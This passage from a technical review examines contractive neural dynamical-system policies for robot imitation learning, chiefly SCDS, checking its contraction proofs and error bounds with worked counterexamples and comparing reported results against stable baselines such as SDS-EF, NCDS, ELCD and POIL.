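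The proof of contraction needs the slope of σ to stay between 0 and 1. Let Δz, Δv and Δw be the differences between two rollouts at the same time. For each neuron, Δw_i lies between 0 and Δv_i, so Δw_i·(Δv_i − Δw_i) ≥ 0. A weighted sum of these products is also non-negative:

ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive weights.

Now measure the gap with a constant contraction metric M, so that V = ΔzᵀMΔz. Adding twice the non-negative sum to V' and collecting terms gives

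V' + 2γV ≤ −(Δz, Δw)ᵀ·Q·(Δz, Δw),

where the symmetric matrix Q has the blocks

- Q₁₁ = −AᵀM − MA − 2γM
- Q₁₂ = −CᵀΛ − MB
- Q₂₂ = 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ.

If Q ≻ 0, V falls at least as fast as e^(−2γt). The latent system then contracts at rate γ, and its overshoot constant is at most √(b/a), where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. Because M does not vary with the state, these constants hold across the whole latent space.

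A system with one latent variable and one neuron, z' = −z + b·tanh(z), shows what the inequality excludes. With M = 1, Λ = λ and γ = 0, the condition becomes 4λ > (λ + b)². Some positive λ satisfies it exactly when b < 1, and λ = 2 − b is then always a solution. With b = 2, no λ satisfies the condition, and the system is indeed not contractive because it has two stable equilibria, near ±1.92.

In the general model, where D is a full matrix, the condition Q₂₂ ≻ 0 also prevents two different neuron outputs from solving the equation for the same z. Two such outputs would satisfy Δv = D·Δw, and the slope condition would then give −ΔwᵀQ₂₂Δw ≥ 0, which contradicts Q₂₂ ≻ 0. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the contraction condition therefore makes the equilibrium layer well-posed automatically.

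Abyaneh and colleagues restate the inequality without the term 2γM but still claim rate γ. Without that term, the inequality proves only that some positive rate exists. Martinelli and colleagues include the term.

### From free parameters to a contractive network

Imposing Q ≻ 0 as a constraint would require solving a matrix optimisation problem repeatedly during training. Martinelli and colleagues instead choose a positive definite Q first and then calculate a network with that Q.

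The trainable parameters are unrestricted matrices X, X_M, Y and U. The first two give

Q = XᵀX + εI and M = X_MᵀX_M + ε_M·I,

which are positive definite because ε and ε_M are small positive constants. The remaining matrices follow from the blocks of Q:

- Λ is half the diagonal part of Q₂₂.
- D = −Λ⁻¹L, where L is the part of Q₂₂ below the diagonal.
- C = Λ⁻¹Uᵀ and B = −M⁻¹(Q₁₂ + U).
- A = −½M⁻¹(Q₁₁ + Y − Yᵀ) − γI.

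Substituting these matrices into the three block formulas returns the original Q. Every setting of the free parameters therefore gives a latent system that contracts at rate γ, even before training or if training stops early. The published construction has no rate term, but adding one only requires subtracting γI from A.

For example, take one latent variable and one neuron, with M = 1, U = 0.95, γ = 0.5 and a Q with rows (2, −1.9) and (−1.9, 2). The formulas give Λ = 1, D = 0, C = 0.95, B = 0.95 and A = −1.5, so the system is

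z' = −1.5z + 0.95·tanh(0.95z).

Its slope is never above −1.5 + 0.9025 = −0.5975, so gaps shrink slightly faster than the required rate of 0.5.

Abyaneh and colleagues state that U = 0 for policies without external inputs, which is probably a mistake. Setting U to zero would make C zero, so the neurons would not depend on the latent state and the latent motion would be linear. Adding neurons then could not improve the fit, but it did in their experiments.

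Revay and colleagues show that contractive discrete-time RENs include all stable linear systems and, if D has the right block structure, deep feedforward networks. Requiring contraction can also improve a model when it suits the task. Martinelli and colleagues trained a contractive REN with about 150 parameters on noisy three-second recordings of a damped pendulum and tested it over eight seconds. It predicted better than a REN without the constraint, which could become unstable after the first three seconds. These advantages would not extend to a pendulum balanced upright, because a contractive model has only one state of rest.

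### Training on positions alone

SCDS learns from recorded states and needs no velocities. In each training step, it encodes the first state of a demonstration, rolls the policy out, and compares the planned states with the recorded ones. A differentiable solver computes the rollout, so backpropagation can trace the error through every solver step to the REN, P and g. Rollouts from many initial states can run in parallel.

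Unlike a loss on velocities, a loss on whole rollouts penalises the position error that builds up from small velocity errors. Training on rollouts also avoids estimating velocities from noisy positions. If each position may be off by 1 mm and the samples are 0.01 seconds apart, a velocity calculated from two neighbouring samples can be off by 20 cm/s.

The rollouts usually have 20 to 50 steps, although Abyaneh and colleagues also mention 50 to 100 for LASA, whose demonstrations have 1,000 samples. Dynamic time warping can compare trajectories of such different lengths. Its minimum over pairings has no usable gradient where the best pairing changes, so soft-DTW replaces it with

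−β·log(Σ e^(−a_i/β)),

where a_i is the total squared distance for pairing i. With β = 0.1, the best pairings dominate the sum, but all of them contribute to the gradient. The result is always at or below the true minimum. Ten pairings with equal totals, for instance, lower it by 0.1·ln 10, or about 0.23, so a soft-DTW loss of zero does not mean a perfect match.

When a rollout starts between demonstrations, SCDS can weight each demonstration by the inverse squared distance between its starting state and the rollout's. If the rollout starts exactly where a demonstration did, that demonstration gets all the weight. Equal weights would penalise the policy even for reproducing one demonstration perfectly, because the rollout would still differ from the others.

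A short horizon reduces the computation needed for training but can miss rapid changes of direction. It can also weaken the contraction guarantee, which applies to the exact solution of z' = f(z). For example, if the solver takes 20 Euler steps per unit of time, each adding the current velocity times the step length, a latent component that should decay at rate 50 is multiplied by 1 − 50/20 = −1.5 at every step, so it grows in magnitude. Martinelli and colleagues warn that discretisation may not preserve contraction. The discrete-time REN avoids this problem because its matrix inequality guarantees contraction from one step to the next. The SCDS code supports both the continuous-time and discrete-time versions.

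### The projection and its pseudoinverse

So far the proof covers z, but the robot follows x = g(P·z). Abyaneh and colleagues claim that this output map preserves contraction and its rate for every setting of the parameters. Their proof first handles the projection u = P·z. If the latent system has overshoot constant α, then

‖u_a(t) − u_b(t)‖ ≤ ‖P‖·α·e^(−γt)·‖z_a(0) − z_b(0)‖.

The last step of the proof must bound the initial latent gap by the gap between u_a(0) and u_b(0). To do this, it divides by σ_min², where σ_min is the smallest singular value of P, the least factor by which P stretches any vector. The paper's lemma gives σ_min without the square. In practice, P has more columns than rows, so it sends some nonzero vectors to zero, and both σ_min and σ_min² are zero.

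The problem also appears in rollouts. The latent system from the first worked example has a matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). If P selects the first coordinate, the latent states (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give u = 0. The rollout from (0, 0) stays at u = 0, while the rollout from (0, 1) follows u = 4t·e^(−t) and reaches about 1.47. The two rollouts start with no gap in u and then separate, so no overshoot constant can bound the gap between them.

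SCDS never starts from such a pair, because it chooses z(0) = P⁺u₀. In the example, P⁺ sets the second coordinate to zero, so a given u₀ has only one latent start. In general, P⁺ = P⁺PP⁺, which gives

‖z_a(0) − z_b(0)‖ ≤ ‖P⁺‖·‖u_a(0) − u_b(0)‖.

The norm ‖P⁺‖ is 1/σ₊, where σ₊ is the smallest nonzero singular value of P. The projected rollouts therefore contract at the same rate γ, with overshoot constant α·‖P‖/σ₊. This repairs the first half of the proof for every nonzero P.

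If the rows of P are linearly independent, then P·P⁺ = I and the plan starts exactly at x₀. The paper's stated condition is linearly independent columns, which is impossible when P has more columns than rows. If the latent space is smaller than the robot's state space, the plan generally starts at some other state, however well the policy is trained.

P could be fixed in advance. When its rows are independent, we can describe z by u = P·z and a vector s for the part of z that P maps to zero. In these coordinates, the latent system is still a REN with the same contraction rate, and it starts at (u₀, 0). A policy that reads the first few latent coordinates and starts the others at zero can therefore represent the same motions. Martinelli and colleagues also start extra latent variables at zero in their pendulum model. Fixing P this way makes ‖P‖/σ₊ equal to 1, but the overshoot may reappear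 in the metric M.

### The coupling layers and a global overshoot constant

For the invertible network g, Abyaneh and colleagues cite the result that invertible maps preserve contraction. As *Diffeomorphic Obstacle Avoidance for Contractive Dynamical Systems via Implicit Representations* (2025) states it, the result comes with a correspondingly transformed metric. The SCDS claim concerns ordinary distance, so it also needs limits on how much g can stretch and compress space. If positive numbers μ and ν satisfy

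μ‖u_a − u_b‖ ≤ ‖g(u_a) − g(u_b)‖ ≤ ν‖u_a − u_b‖

for all pairs, g is bi-Lipschitz, and the overshoot constant for the robot is at most ν/μ times the constant for u. The contraction rate stays at γ.

SCDS uses affine coupling layers, which generally have no such bounds over the whole space, even when their scale factors are bounded. An example is the planar layer x₁ = u₁, x₂ = u₂·e^(sin u₁), where u follows u' = −u and the scale factor e^(sin u₁) stays between 0.37 and 2.72. Suppose one rollout starts at u = (π/2, h) and another starts a tiny distance away in u₁. Their initial gap in x₂ is negligible because the sine is flat at π/2. As u₁ decreases, the two scale factors begin to differ, and multiplying by u₂ magnifies this difference. The distance between the rollouts in x grows to about 5.5 times its initial size for h = 10 and about 55 times for h = 100, so no single overshoot constant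 works for every h.

On a bounded workspace, a smooth g has finite bounds, so SCDS contracts there in ordinary distance. But training does not compute or limit the overshoot constant. Abyaneh and colleagues estimate it by sampling, which can miss the worst pair of starting points.

One remedy is to remove the scale factors and keep only the shifts. If the shift in a layer changes by at most L times the change in its inputs, neither the layer nor its inverse can increase the distance between two points by more than a factor of 1 + L. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) derives such bounds for additive coupling blocks.

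*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) offers a more flexible remedy, BiLipNet. Its layers have the form F(u) = μu + H(u), and a construction similar to that of RENs guarantees the chosen values of μ and ν whatever values the free parameters take. Between these layers, the network rotates or reflects the coordinates, which does not change distances. The network's ν/μ ratio is at most the product of its layers' ratios, so eight layers with a ratio of 1.5 give at most about 26.

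BiLipNet would suit SCDS computationally because its forward pass is explicit, and SCDS would need the iterative solver for its inverse only once per rollout, to encode the start. However, a tighter limit on ν/μ also restricts how strongly g can bend a motion. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) extends the idea to RENs, but its bounds relate input signals to output signals. SCDS has no input signal, so those bounds would not replace the ones on g.

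### Where the motion ends

Abyaneh and colleagues remove the constant offsets from the REN, so if σ(0) = 0, as with tanh, the latent equilibrium is z = 0 and every rollout converges to g(0). Contraction guarantees this convergence for any parameters, but only training makes g(0) the demonstrated target.

The loss covers a limited number of steps, so a rollout can match a demonstration over the training horizon and then drift past the target towards g(0). This is more likely when contraction is slow. If the horizon lasts one unit of time and γ = 1, even a latent system without overshoot may have 37% of its initial distance left to cover when the horizon ends.

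When all demonstrations share a target x*, a small change would remove the problem:

x(t) = g(P·z(t)) − g(0) + x*.

The map from u to x remains invertible, and every rollout now converges to x* regardless of training. The Robomimic demonstrations don't share a target, so the end point must remain trainable for them.

### What the coupling layers and latent dimensions add

The REN contracts in a constant metric M. Coupling layers make the metric vary with the robot's state, which allows more kinds of motion.

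Abyaneh and colleagues measured the effect of the coupling layers by training SCDS with and without them. They also trained a third version without them but with more neurons in the REN. The table gives the soft-DTW error for motions that begin at the demonstrated starting points, where lower is better.

| Policy | LASA-2D | LASA-4D | Robomimic-6D | Robomimic-14D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDS | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.37 | 4.10 ± 0.40 |
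| No coupling layers | 2.41 ± 0.75 | 3.38 ± 0.42 | 2.23 ± 0.74 | 8.24 ± 0.64 |
| No coupling layers, more neurons | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.88 ± 0.26 | 4.87 ± 0.32 |

Removing the coupling layers at least doubled the error, but adding neurons recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and gave the best result on two of the four data sets. The layers are therefore not essential for accuracy. Abyaneh and colleagues keep them because the version with more neurons took much longer to train, though they do not report its training time.

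The slower version, without coupling layers, has a theoretical advantage that the paper does not mention. Because x = P·z, its overshoot constant is at most √(b/a)·‖P‖/σ₊ across the whole state space, a bound that can be calculated directly from the trained matrices. This may be worth the longer training for a user who needs a guarantee in ordinary distance.

There is less evidence on the effect of latent dimension. Abyaneh and colleagues plotted rollouts for one planar LASA motion from policies with latent spaces of different sizes. The policy with the smallest latent space imitated the motion poorly, and accuracy improved as the dimension increased. This is plausible because a projection of many latent components, each decaying or oscillating at its own rate, can trace more shapes than a projection of two. Abyaneh and colleagues give no error figures for this test, so it does not show at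 what dimension accuracy stops improving much.

They also replaced the REN with an ordinary recurrent network and kept the rest of the policy. Some rollouts from unfamiliar starts then diverged, so the coupling layers alone do not provide stability.

### The price of a high contraction rate

The user can fix γ or let training adjust it. The reported values range from 1.0 to 18.6. To encourage faster contraction, Abyaneh and colleagues subtract μ·(h(γ) − c) from the loss, where μ and c are constants, and suggest h(γ) = 1/(γ − γ₀)² with a baseline rate γ₀. If μ is positive and γ starts above γ₀, minimising the loss pulls γ down towards γ₀, which is the opposite of what they intend. A negative μ would push γ up.

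A higher contraction rate γ reduces the range of motions the policy can reproduce. Suppose the training horizon lasts one unit of time, as in the proof of the SCDS error bound, and an expert is still half the initial distance from the goal at the halfway point. A rollout with the same timing must satisfy 0.5 ≤ α·e^(−γ/2), where α is here the overshoot constant for the robot's state. With γ = 1, α must be at least 0.82, which always holds because α is never below 1. With γ = 18.6, α must be at least about 5,500, and the bound then barely constrains the early part of the motion.

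The policy can avoid such a large α by covering most of the path early in the rollout and slowing down near the goal. Soft-DTW barely penalises this change of timing, which may help to explain how SCDS combines high rates with accurate paths. The change would not be acceptable in a task that depends on the expert's speed.

Abyaneh and colleagues say that coupling layers of moderate size make up for much of the lost flexibility. On Snake, a winding motion harder than most LASA shapes, the average DTW error rose about 31%, from 0.074 at a low contraction rate to 0.097 at high rates.

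## How much better do contractive policies recover than stable or cloned ones?

By the converse theorem, a smooth policy with an exponentially stable goal is contractive in some metric on every bounded region around that goal. If the policy is designed to be contractive, the designer also knows the metric and the contraction rate γ in advance, and can use them to calculate how far a push or an imitation error can move the robot from its path.

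### How far a disturbance can move the robot

Suppose one rollout follows x' = f(x) and another follows x' = f(x) + d(t), where the disturbance d never exceeds a size D. Let f contract at rate γ in a constant metric M whose eigenvalues lie between a and b, and measure the gap Δx by s = √(ΔxᵀMΔx). Contraction shrinks s at a rate of at least γs, while the disturbance can increase it at a rate of at most √b·D:

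s' ≤ −γs + √b·D.

Solving this inequality and converting back to ordinary distance, with α = √(b/a), gives

‖Δx(t)‖ ≤ α·e^(−γt)·‖Δx(0)‖ + (α·D/γ)·(1 − e^(−γt)).

The first term is the usual contraction bound. The second levels off at α·D/γ, so a lasting push never moves the robot further than this from the path it would have followed from the same start without the push. The formula also covers imperfect imitation if d is the difference between the expert's velocity and the policy's.

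The bound depends on α/γ, so a faster contraction rate γ does not always improve it. One example is the linear policy whose matrix has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). Stretching its second coordinate by 4 proves γ = 0.5 with α = 4, so a disturbance of 1 cm/s moves the robot by at most 8 cm. Stretching by 8 proves a faster rate, γ = 0.75, but α rises to 8 and the bound worsens to 10.7 cm. A factor of 4 gives the smallest bound, though a constant disturbance of 1 cm/s can actually shift the robot by at most about 4.2 cm.

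Asymptotic stability alone gives no such bound, and Jaffe and colleagues point out that robustness to disturbances then needs a separate proof. For example, a constant push of 0.001 moves the resting point of x' = −x³ from 0 to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the push. The goal of the policy x' = −x/(1 + x²) is also globally asymptotically stable, but under a constant push of 0.01, a robot that starts beyond x = 100 drifts away forever.

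Exponential stability can close this gap at the goal. If the distance to the goal falls at a relative rate of at least c in every state, as it does in ELCD's latent space, the same calculation bounds the final distance by D/c. The calculation does not bound the deviation on the way to the goal, because an ELCD policy may have no single overshoot constant that holds for all starting states.

The disturbance bound also applies to moving goals. Suppose a robot follows an object on a conveyor belt with the policy x' = f(x − p), where p is the object's position. Relative to the object, the belt's speed v acts as a disturbance, so the robot eventually trails by at most α·v/γ, or 2.5 cm if α = 1, γ = 2 per second and the belt moves at 5 cm/s. Bullo and colleagues prove a more general result for equilibria that depend on a changing parameter, and show that a correction based on the parameter's known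 rate of change makes the error decay exponentially to zero. For the conveyor belt, the correction adds v to the policy's velocity.

These results hold only if the disturbance acts on the state that contracts. In SCDS, the constant metric is defined on the latent state, and a push on the arm does not change the plan until the robot encodes its new state. Each encoding starts a new rollout, so the overshoot constant can apply again.

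### The SCDS error bound

Abyaneh and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a rollout from an unfamiliar start. There are N demonstrations with H samples each, and a rollout lasts one unit of time. Let r_m be the distance from the new start to the start of demonstration m, and let R be an upper limit on the sum of these distances. The loss is a weighted average of the mean squared errors against the demonstrations, with weights proportional to 1/r_m². The theorem states that

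loss ≤ E + q·α²R²/N, with q = (1 − e^(−2γ)) / (H·(1 − e^(−2γ/H))).

E is the weighted average of the policy's errors when it starts exactly where the demonstrations did. For H = 50, q is about 0.44 at γ = 1 and 0.11 at γ = 5, so faster contraction reduces the second term if α stays the same.

The proof compares the new rollout with the rollout from each demonstrated start, then each of those rollouts with its demonstration. Contraction limits the gap between the two rollouts at step i to α·e^(−γi/H)·r_m, and averaging the square of this bound over all steps gives q·α²·r_m². The weighted average of the r_m² is their harmonic mean. This is at most their ordinary mean, which is at most R²/N.

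The proof mistakenly combines the two comparisons by applying the triangle inequality to squared errors, for which it does not hold. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

The theorem can fail as a result. Let the policy be x' = −x, so that α = γ = 1, and let H = 50. The only demonstration starts at 2 and follows e^(−t) from its second sample on. The policy's rollout from 2 is 2e^(−t), and its rollout from 3 is 3e^(−t), so R = 1. The theorem bounds the loss for the rollout from 3 at 0.86, but the actual loss is 1.70.

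A factor of 2 on both terms repairs the bound, because (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v². The corrected version is

loss ≤ 2E + 2q·α²R²/N.

A tighter corrected bound uses root-mean-square errors, which do obey the triangle inequality: √loss ≤ √E + α·R·√(q/N). In the example, this limits the loss to 1.72, just above its actual value.

Abyaneh and colleagues print bounds of 0.49 for LASA-2D, 1.33 for LASA-4D, 1.43 for Robomimic-6D and 2.91 for Robomimic-14D. Correcting the mistake doubles them to 0.98, 2.66, 2.86 and 5.82. The measured errors were 0.32, 1.09, 0.89 and 2.68, below even the printed bounds, so the mistake did not show up in these tests.

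Even the doubled values are not certified, because Abyaneh and colleagues estimated α by random sampling. If one pair in a thousand overshoots more than the rest, a sample of a thousand random pairs has a 37% chance of missing every such pair. The same sampling could estimate α and γ for SDS-EF, so this kind of bound is not specific to SCDS.

The last step of the proof, which replaces a weighted average with R²/N, can also be very loose. Suppose there are seven demonstrations, and a new start lies 1 cm from the nearest demonstrated start and 5 cm from each of the other six. Then R is 31 cm and R²/N is 137 cm², but the weighted average is only 5.6 cm². A user who knows the starting state can calculate the average instead, which makes the second term about 24 times smaller in this example.

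### Recovery from unfamiliar starts

The main experiment compares SCDS with behaviour cloning and two stable baselines, SNDS and SDS-EF. For each test, Abyaneh and colleagues chose a demonstration at random and then a start within 10% of the first state's norm from that state. On LASA, where the target is the origin, this limit is 10% of the first state's distance to the target. On Robomimic, the limit depends on the choice of origin and units, and the 14-dimensional state mixes joint angles with joint velocities.

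All four methods reproduced the LASA motions well from the demonstrated starting points, with mean squared errors between 0.02 and 0.05. The Robomimic errors were larger, at 0.50 to 0.65 in six dimensions and 1.68 to 3.30 in fourteen. SDS-EF had a slightly lower error than SCDS on Robomimic-6D (0.50 against 0.56).

The differences were much larger from unfamiliar starts:

| Data and measure | Behaviour cloning | SNDS | SDS-EF | SCDS |
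|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASA-2D, squared error | 8.63 ± 4.05 | 2.73 ± 1.67 | 1.78 ± 0.34 | 0.32 ± 0.15 |
| LASA-2D, soft-DTW | 16.25 ± 5.27 | 6.91 ± 1.46 | 7.13 ± 1.51 | 1.72 ± 0.54 |
| LASA-4D, squared error | 19.25 ± 7.34 | 3.65 ± 2.12 | 2.33 ± 0.47 | 1.09 ± 0.21 |
| LASA-4D, soft-DTW | 27.48 ± 6.83 | 9.85 ± 0.63 | 10.21 ± 1.98 | 2.58 ± 0.30 |
| Robomimic-6D, squared error | 11.05 ± 7.41 | 1.58 ± 0.93 | 1.15 ± 0.81 | 0.89 ± 0.26 |
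| Robomimic-6D, soft-DTW | 19.94 ± 9.57 | 3.27 ± 1.88 | 2.67 ± 1.40 | 1.71 ± 0.53 |
| Robomimic-14D, squared error | 44.98 ± 15.11 | 6.88 ± 2.16 | 11.10 ± 2.10 | 2.68 ± 0.65 |
| Robomimic-14D, soft-DTW | 37.82 ± 14.13 | 12.17 ± 2.70 | 10.44 ± 1.66 | 6.27 ± 0.48 |

SCDS had the lowest average error in every row. Compared with the better stable baseline, its squared error was 5.6 times lower on LASA-2D, 2.1 times on LASA-4D, 1.3 times on Robomimic-6D and 2.6 times on Robomimic-14D. Squaring exaggerates these ratios, so a squared error 5.6 times lower corresponds to a typical distance about 2.4 times smaller. On Robomimic-6D, the spreads of SDS-EF and SCDS overlap, so their squared errors are not clearly different.

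Most of the improvement over behaviour cloning came with stability alone. On LASA-2D, replacing behaviour cloning with the stable policy SDS-EF reduced the squared error by 6.85, and replacing SDS-EF with the contractive policy SCDS reduced it by another 1.46. The better stable baseline achieved 82% of the reduction from behaviour cloning to SCDS on LASA-2D, and 90% to 97% on the other data sets.

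Abyaneh and colleagues repeated the LASA tests with starts up to 25% away instead of 10%. In two dimensions, the squared error was 13.81 for behaviour cloning, 4.64 for SNDS, 2.67 for SDS-EF and 0.57 for SCDS. In four dimensions, the errors were 32.73, 6.57, 4.19 and 1.44, in the same order. SCDS still had the lowest error, and the error of SDS-EF, the better stable baseline, was 4.7 times as high in two dimensions and 2.9 times as high in four.

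A radius 2.5 times as large makes the squared displacement 6.25 times as large, but these squared errors rose by factors of only 1.3 to 1.8. This may be partly due to how the loss is calculated. Unless the start was demonstrated, the loss averages over all the demonstrations instead of using only the matching one, so even a perfect return to the nearest demonstration leaves some error. This part of the error is probably similar for all four methods, so it should not change their order, but it makes recovery look worse than it is.

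On Snake, the harder winding motion, SCDS had a lower average DTW error than the 0.158 reported for SNDS, even at high contraction rates. Abyaneh and colleagues also ran SCDS on two robots in the Isaac Lab simulator, each from 50 unfamiliar starts. The soft-DTW error was 3.68 for a Franka arm on the Lift task and 1.94 for a wheeled Jackal robot following a sine curve. They give no baseline results for these two tests.

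### How much of the gain comes from contraction?

SCDS differs from the baselines in more than its guarantee. It trains on whole rollouts with soft-DTW, which is also one of the test measures, while the baselines learn from positions and velocities. It has extra latent dimensions, which SDS-EF lacks. Errors from demonstrated starts are similar, which suggests that a better fit does not explain the gain. The loss and the larger latent space could still affect how each policy behaves from other starts.

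Theory also doesn't clearly separate SCDS from SDS-EF. Both are contractive on a bounded workspace, although the SCDS paper presents SDS-EF as merely stable. Training doesn't limit the overshoot constant of either, so the experiments compare two policies with different contraction rates and different, unknown overshoot constants. In the published plots, rollouts converged to each other sooner under SCDS policies with higher contraction rates.

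The test that replaced the REN with an ordinary recurrent network is better controlled. When rollouts began at points spread evenly around the demonstrated starting points, the average distance between them fell with the REN and grew with the ordinary network. This is good evidence that the REN causes the rollouts to converge. But the test compares contraction with no guarantee at all, so it does not show whether a latent model that was only stable would have done nearly as well.

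Pérez-Dattari and colleagues tested the effect of stability by training their flow-matching policy with and without its stability terms. None of the papers compared here reports a similar test for contraction, which would require training the same network on the same loss three times, once without a guarantee, once with stability alone, and once with contraction.

The choice of error measure also favours contraction. Suppose an expert reaches one metre straight ahead at constant speed, and the robot starts 10 cm to the side of the expert's start. A stable policy that heads straight for the goal at the same pace closes the sideways gap at a constant rate, with a mean squared error of 33 cm². A policy that contracts towards the expert's path with γ = 5 and α = 1 has a mean squared error of 10 cm². Both policies bring the robot to the goal, so the difference may not matter if the task is to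 pick up a cup. But returning to the path can determine whether the robot succeeds at writing a letter or passing through a gap that the expert passed through.

Abyaneh and colleagues report no task success rates for SCDS. This omission matters most on Robomimic, where the 6- and 14-dimensional states describe the arm but not the object. They write that with many demonstrations, the policy contracts to an average behaviour. If the object was in a different place in each demonstration, an average motion can stay near all the recorded paths and still close the gripper beside the object.

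### Accuracy of NCDS and ELCD

Abyaneh and colleagues could not include NCDS because it had no official public implementation. In the original NCDS experiments, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues compared it with the stable methods SEDS, SDS-EF and Imitation Flow. Imitation Flow uses an invertible network to map the demonstrations to a stable stochastic system. The experiments used ten LASA shapes, and stacked two or four of them to get 4- and 8-dimensional motions. They also used five joint-space trajectories recorded on a seven-joint robot. The table gives the DTW distance, where lower is better.

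| Method | LASA-2D | LASA-4D | LASA-8D | Seven-joint robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDS-EF | 0.72 ± 0.12 | 3.23 ± 0.34 | 10.22 ± 0.40 | 5.11 ± 0.30 |
| Imitation Flow | 0.80 ± 0.24 | 0.79 ± 0.22 | 4.69 ± 0.52 | 2.63 ± 0.37 |
| SEDS | 1.60 ± 0.44 | 3.08 ± 0.20 | 4.85 ± 1.64 | 2.69 ± 0.18 |
| NCDS | 1.37 ± 0.40 | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 2.28 ± 0.24 | 1.18 ± 0.16 |

In two dimensions, the stable methods SDS-EF and Imitation Flow had a little over half the error of NCDS. Imitation Flow also had slightly lower error in four dimensions. NCDS was clearly best on the two hardest data sets, which Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to its low-dimensional latent space, which the baselines lacked. In the 4- and 8-dimensional tests, NCDS had to learn only a two-dimensional motion. Its advantage is therefore better evidence for the benefits of compression than for those of contraction, which the NCDS construction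 does not guarantee.

The ELCD experiments include NCDS, SDS-EF and the correction method of Manek and Kolter. Jaffe and colleagues added simulated data from pendulums with several links and from gradient descent on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation test with a long curved valley. They report averages over ten runs.

| Data | ELCD | NCDS | SDS-EF | Manek and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
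| LASA-2D | 0.12 ± 0.11 | 0.59 ± 0.61 | 1.05 ± 0.25 | 0.37 ± 0.32 |
| LASA-4D | 0.80 ± 0.54 | 2.19 ± 1.23 | 2.24 ± 0.12 | 2.49 ± 2.4 |
| LASA-8D | 1.52 ± 0.61 | 5.04 ± 0.77 | 2.66 ± 0.63 | 5.26 ± 0.50 |
| Pendulum-4D | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 1.35 ± 2.26 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.11 |
| Pendulum-8D | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 2.88 ± 0.69 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| Pendulum-16D | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 1.65 ± 0.31 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 1.86 ± 0.14 |
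| Rosenbrock-8D | 1.22 ± 0.01 | 2.74 ± 0.15 | 1.90 ± 0.16 | did not converge |
| Rosenbrock-16D | 2.57 ± 0.09 | 3.68 ± 0.12 | 3.57 ± 0.66 | did not converge |

ELCD had the lowest average error on every data set, although its lead over SDS-EF on the 16-dimensional pendulum is negligible. Jaffe and colleagues believe the skew-symmetric part explains this accuracy. If they are right, the gain comes from greater flexibility, because that part does not make the policy more contractive.

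Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues found that SDS-EF did better than NCDS on LASA-2D and much worse on LASA-8D, while Jaffe and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. The absolute values are not comparable, because Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues add up distances along the trajectories and Jaffe and colleagues average them over standardised data, but this should not change the order of the methods. Differences in implementation and training seem to matter at least as much as the type of guarantee. One known difference is that Jaffe and colleagues trained the NCDS encoder and policy together instead of in two steps.

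Neither table measures recovery, because the rollouts began where the demonstrations did. Both papers plot rollouts from other starting points. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues also pushed a physical arm off its path while it drew a sine curve. The arm adapted and completed the drawing, but they give no error figures for this test.

### Task success and noisy states

For tasks defined by a final pose, stability can be enough. *POIL* (2026) describes a stable policy that learns from one demonstration. It moves chosen points on an object to their target positions by following the gradient of an error function. Its rotational part has three resting orientations besides the goal, but the starts that lead to them form a set of measure zero, so the policy reaches the goal from almost every start. It is still not globally contractive, because two rollouts at different resting orientations never converge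 to each other.

This policy succeeded in all 100 trials on each of four tasks, even when it started outside the region used to collect data for a competing method. The tasks were picking and placing a cube, inserting a mug, reshelving an object and hanging a bag. Point Policy, a learned policy without this guarantee, succeeded in 25% to 54% of such trials after one demonstration. After 50 demonstrations, it reached 100% on two tasks, 84% on mug insertion and 57% on reshelving. Instant Policy, which also received one demonstration, succeeded in 100% of trials with the cube but at most 19% on the other tasks.

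A hundred successes in a hundred trials imply a true success rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence. The comparison does not isolate the effect of stability, because *POIL* also uses a different task description. But it shows that a robot can recover reliably without a contraction guarantee when the route does not matter.

*Contractive Diffusion Policies*, by Abyaneh and colleagues, also reports success rates, but the contraction there concerns how a diffusion policy generates each action, not the robot's motion. BC-GMM, a simpler form of behaviour cloning that predicts a Gaussian mixture over actions, succeeded in 50% of the Robomimic trials on average. The U-Net diffusion policy did far better even without the contraction penalty, which added only two percentage points. Abyaneh and colleagues write that contraction "does not yield universal gains".

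*Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning* (Shen, Peng and Huang, 2025) tests how noise in the measured state affects policies. The paper's method, DeCIL, first predicts the robot's next state from its current state. A second network takes the current state and this prediction, and outputs a corrected prediction and an action. During training, the second network receives the true next state with added noise and learns to remove the noise, which should make it less sensitive to errors in the prediction.

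This training encourages contraction but does not guarantee it, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The second network can remove all the noise by predicting the next state from the current state alone. Its sensitivity to the noisy input is then zero, but errors in the current state may grow as fast as before. In their test on a simple sine curve, moderate training noise reduced the sensitivity most. With more noise, the benefit shrank as the network relied more on the current state, which fits this explanation.

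In simulated manipulation tasks with ten demonstrations each, the benefit of DeCIL depended strongly on the task. On Drawer Close, the highest noise level reduced the reward of behaviour cloning from 4,253 to 824 and that of a diffusion policy from 4,274 to 242, while DeCIL's reward fell only from 4,378 to 4,002. On Button Press, DeCIL earned less reward than behaviour cloning when there was no noise (2,984 against 3,317) but much more at a noise level of 0.001 (2,588 against 1,329). On Coffee Pull, where noise did little harm, DeCIL had a lower average reward than behaviour cloning at every noise level.

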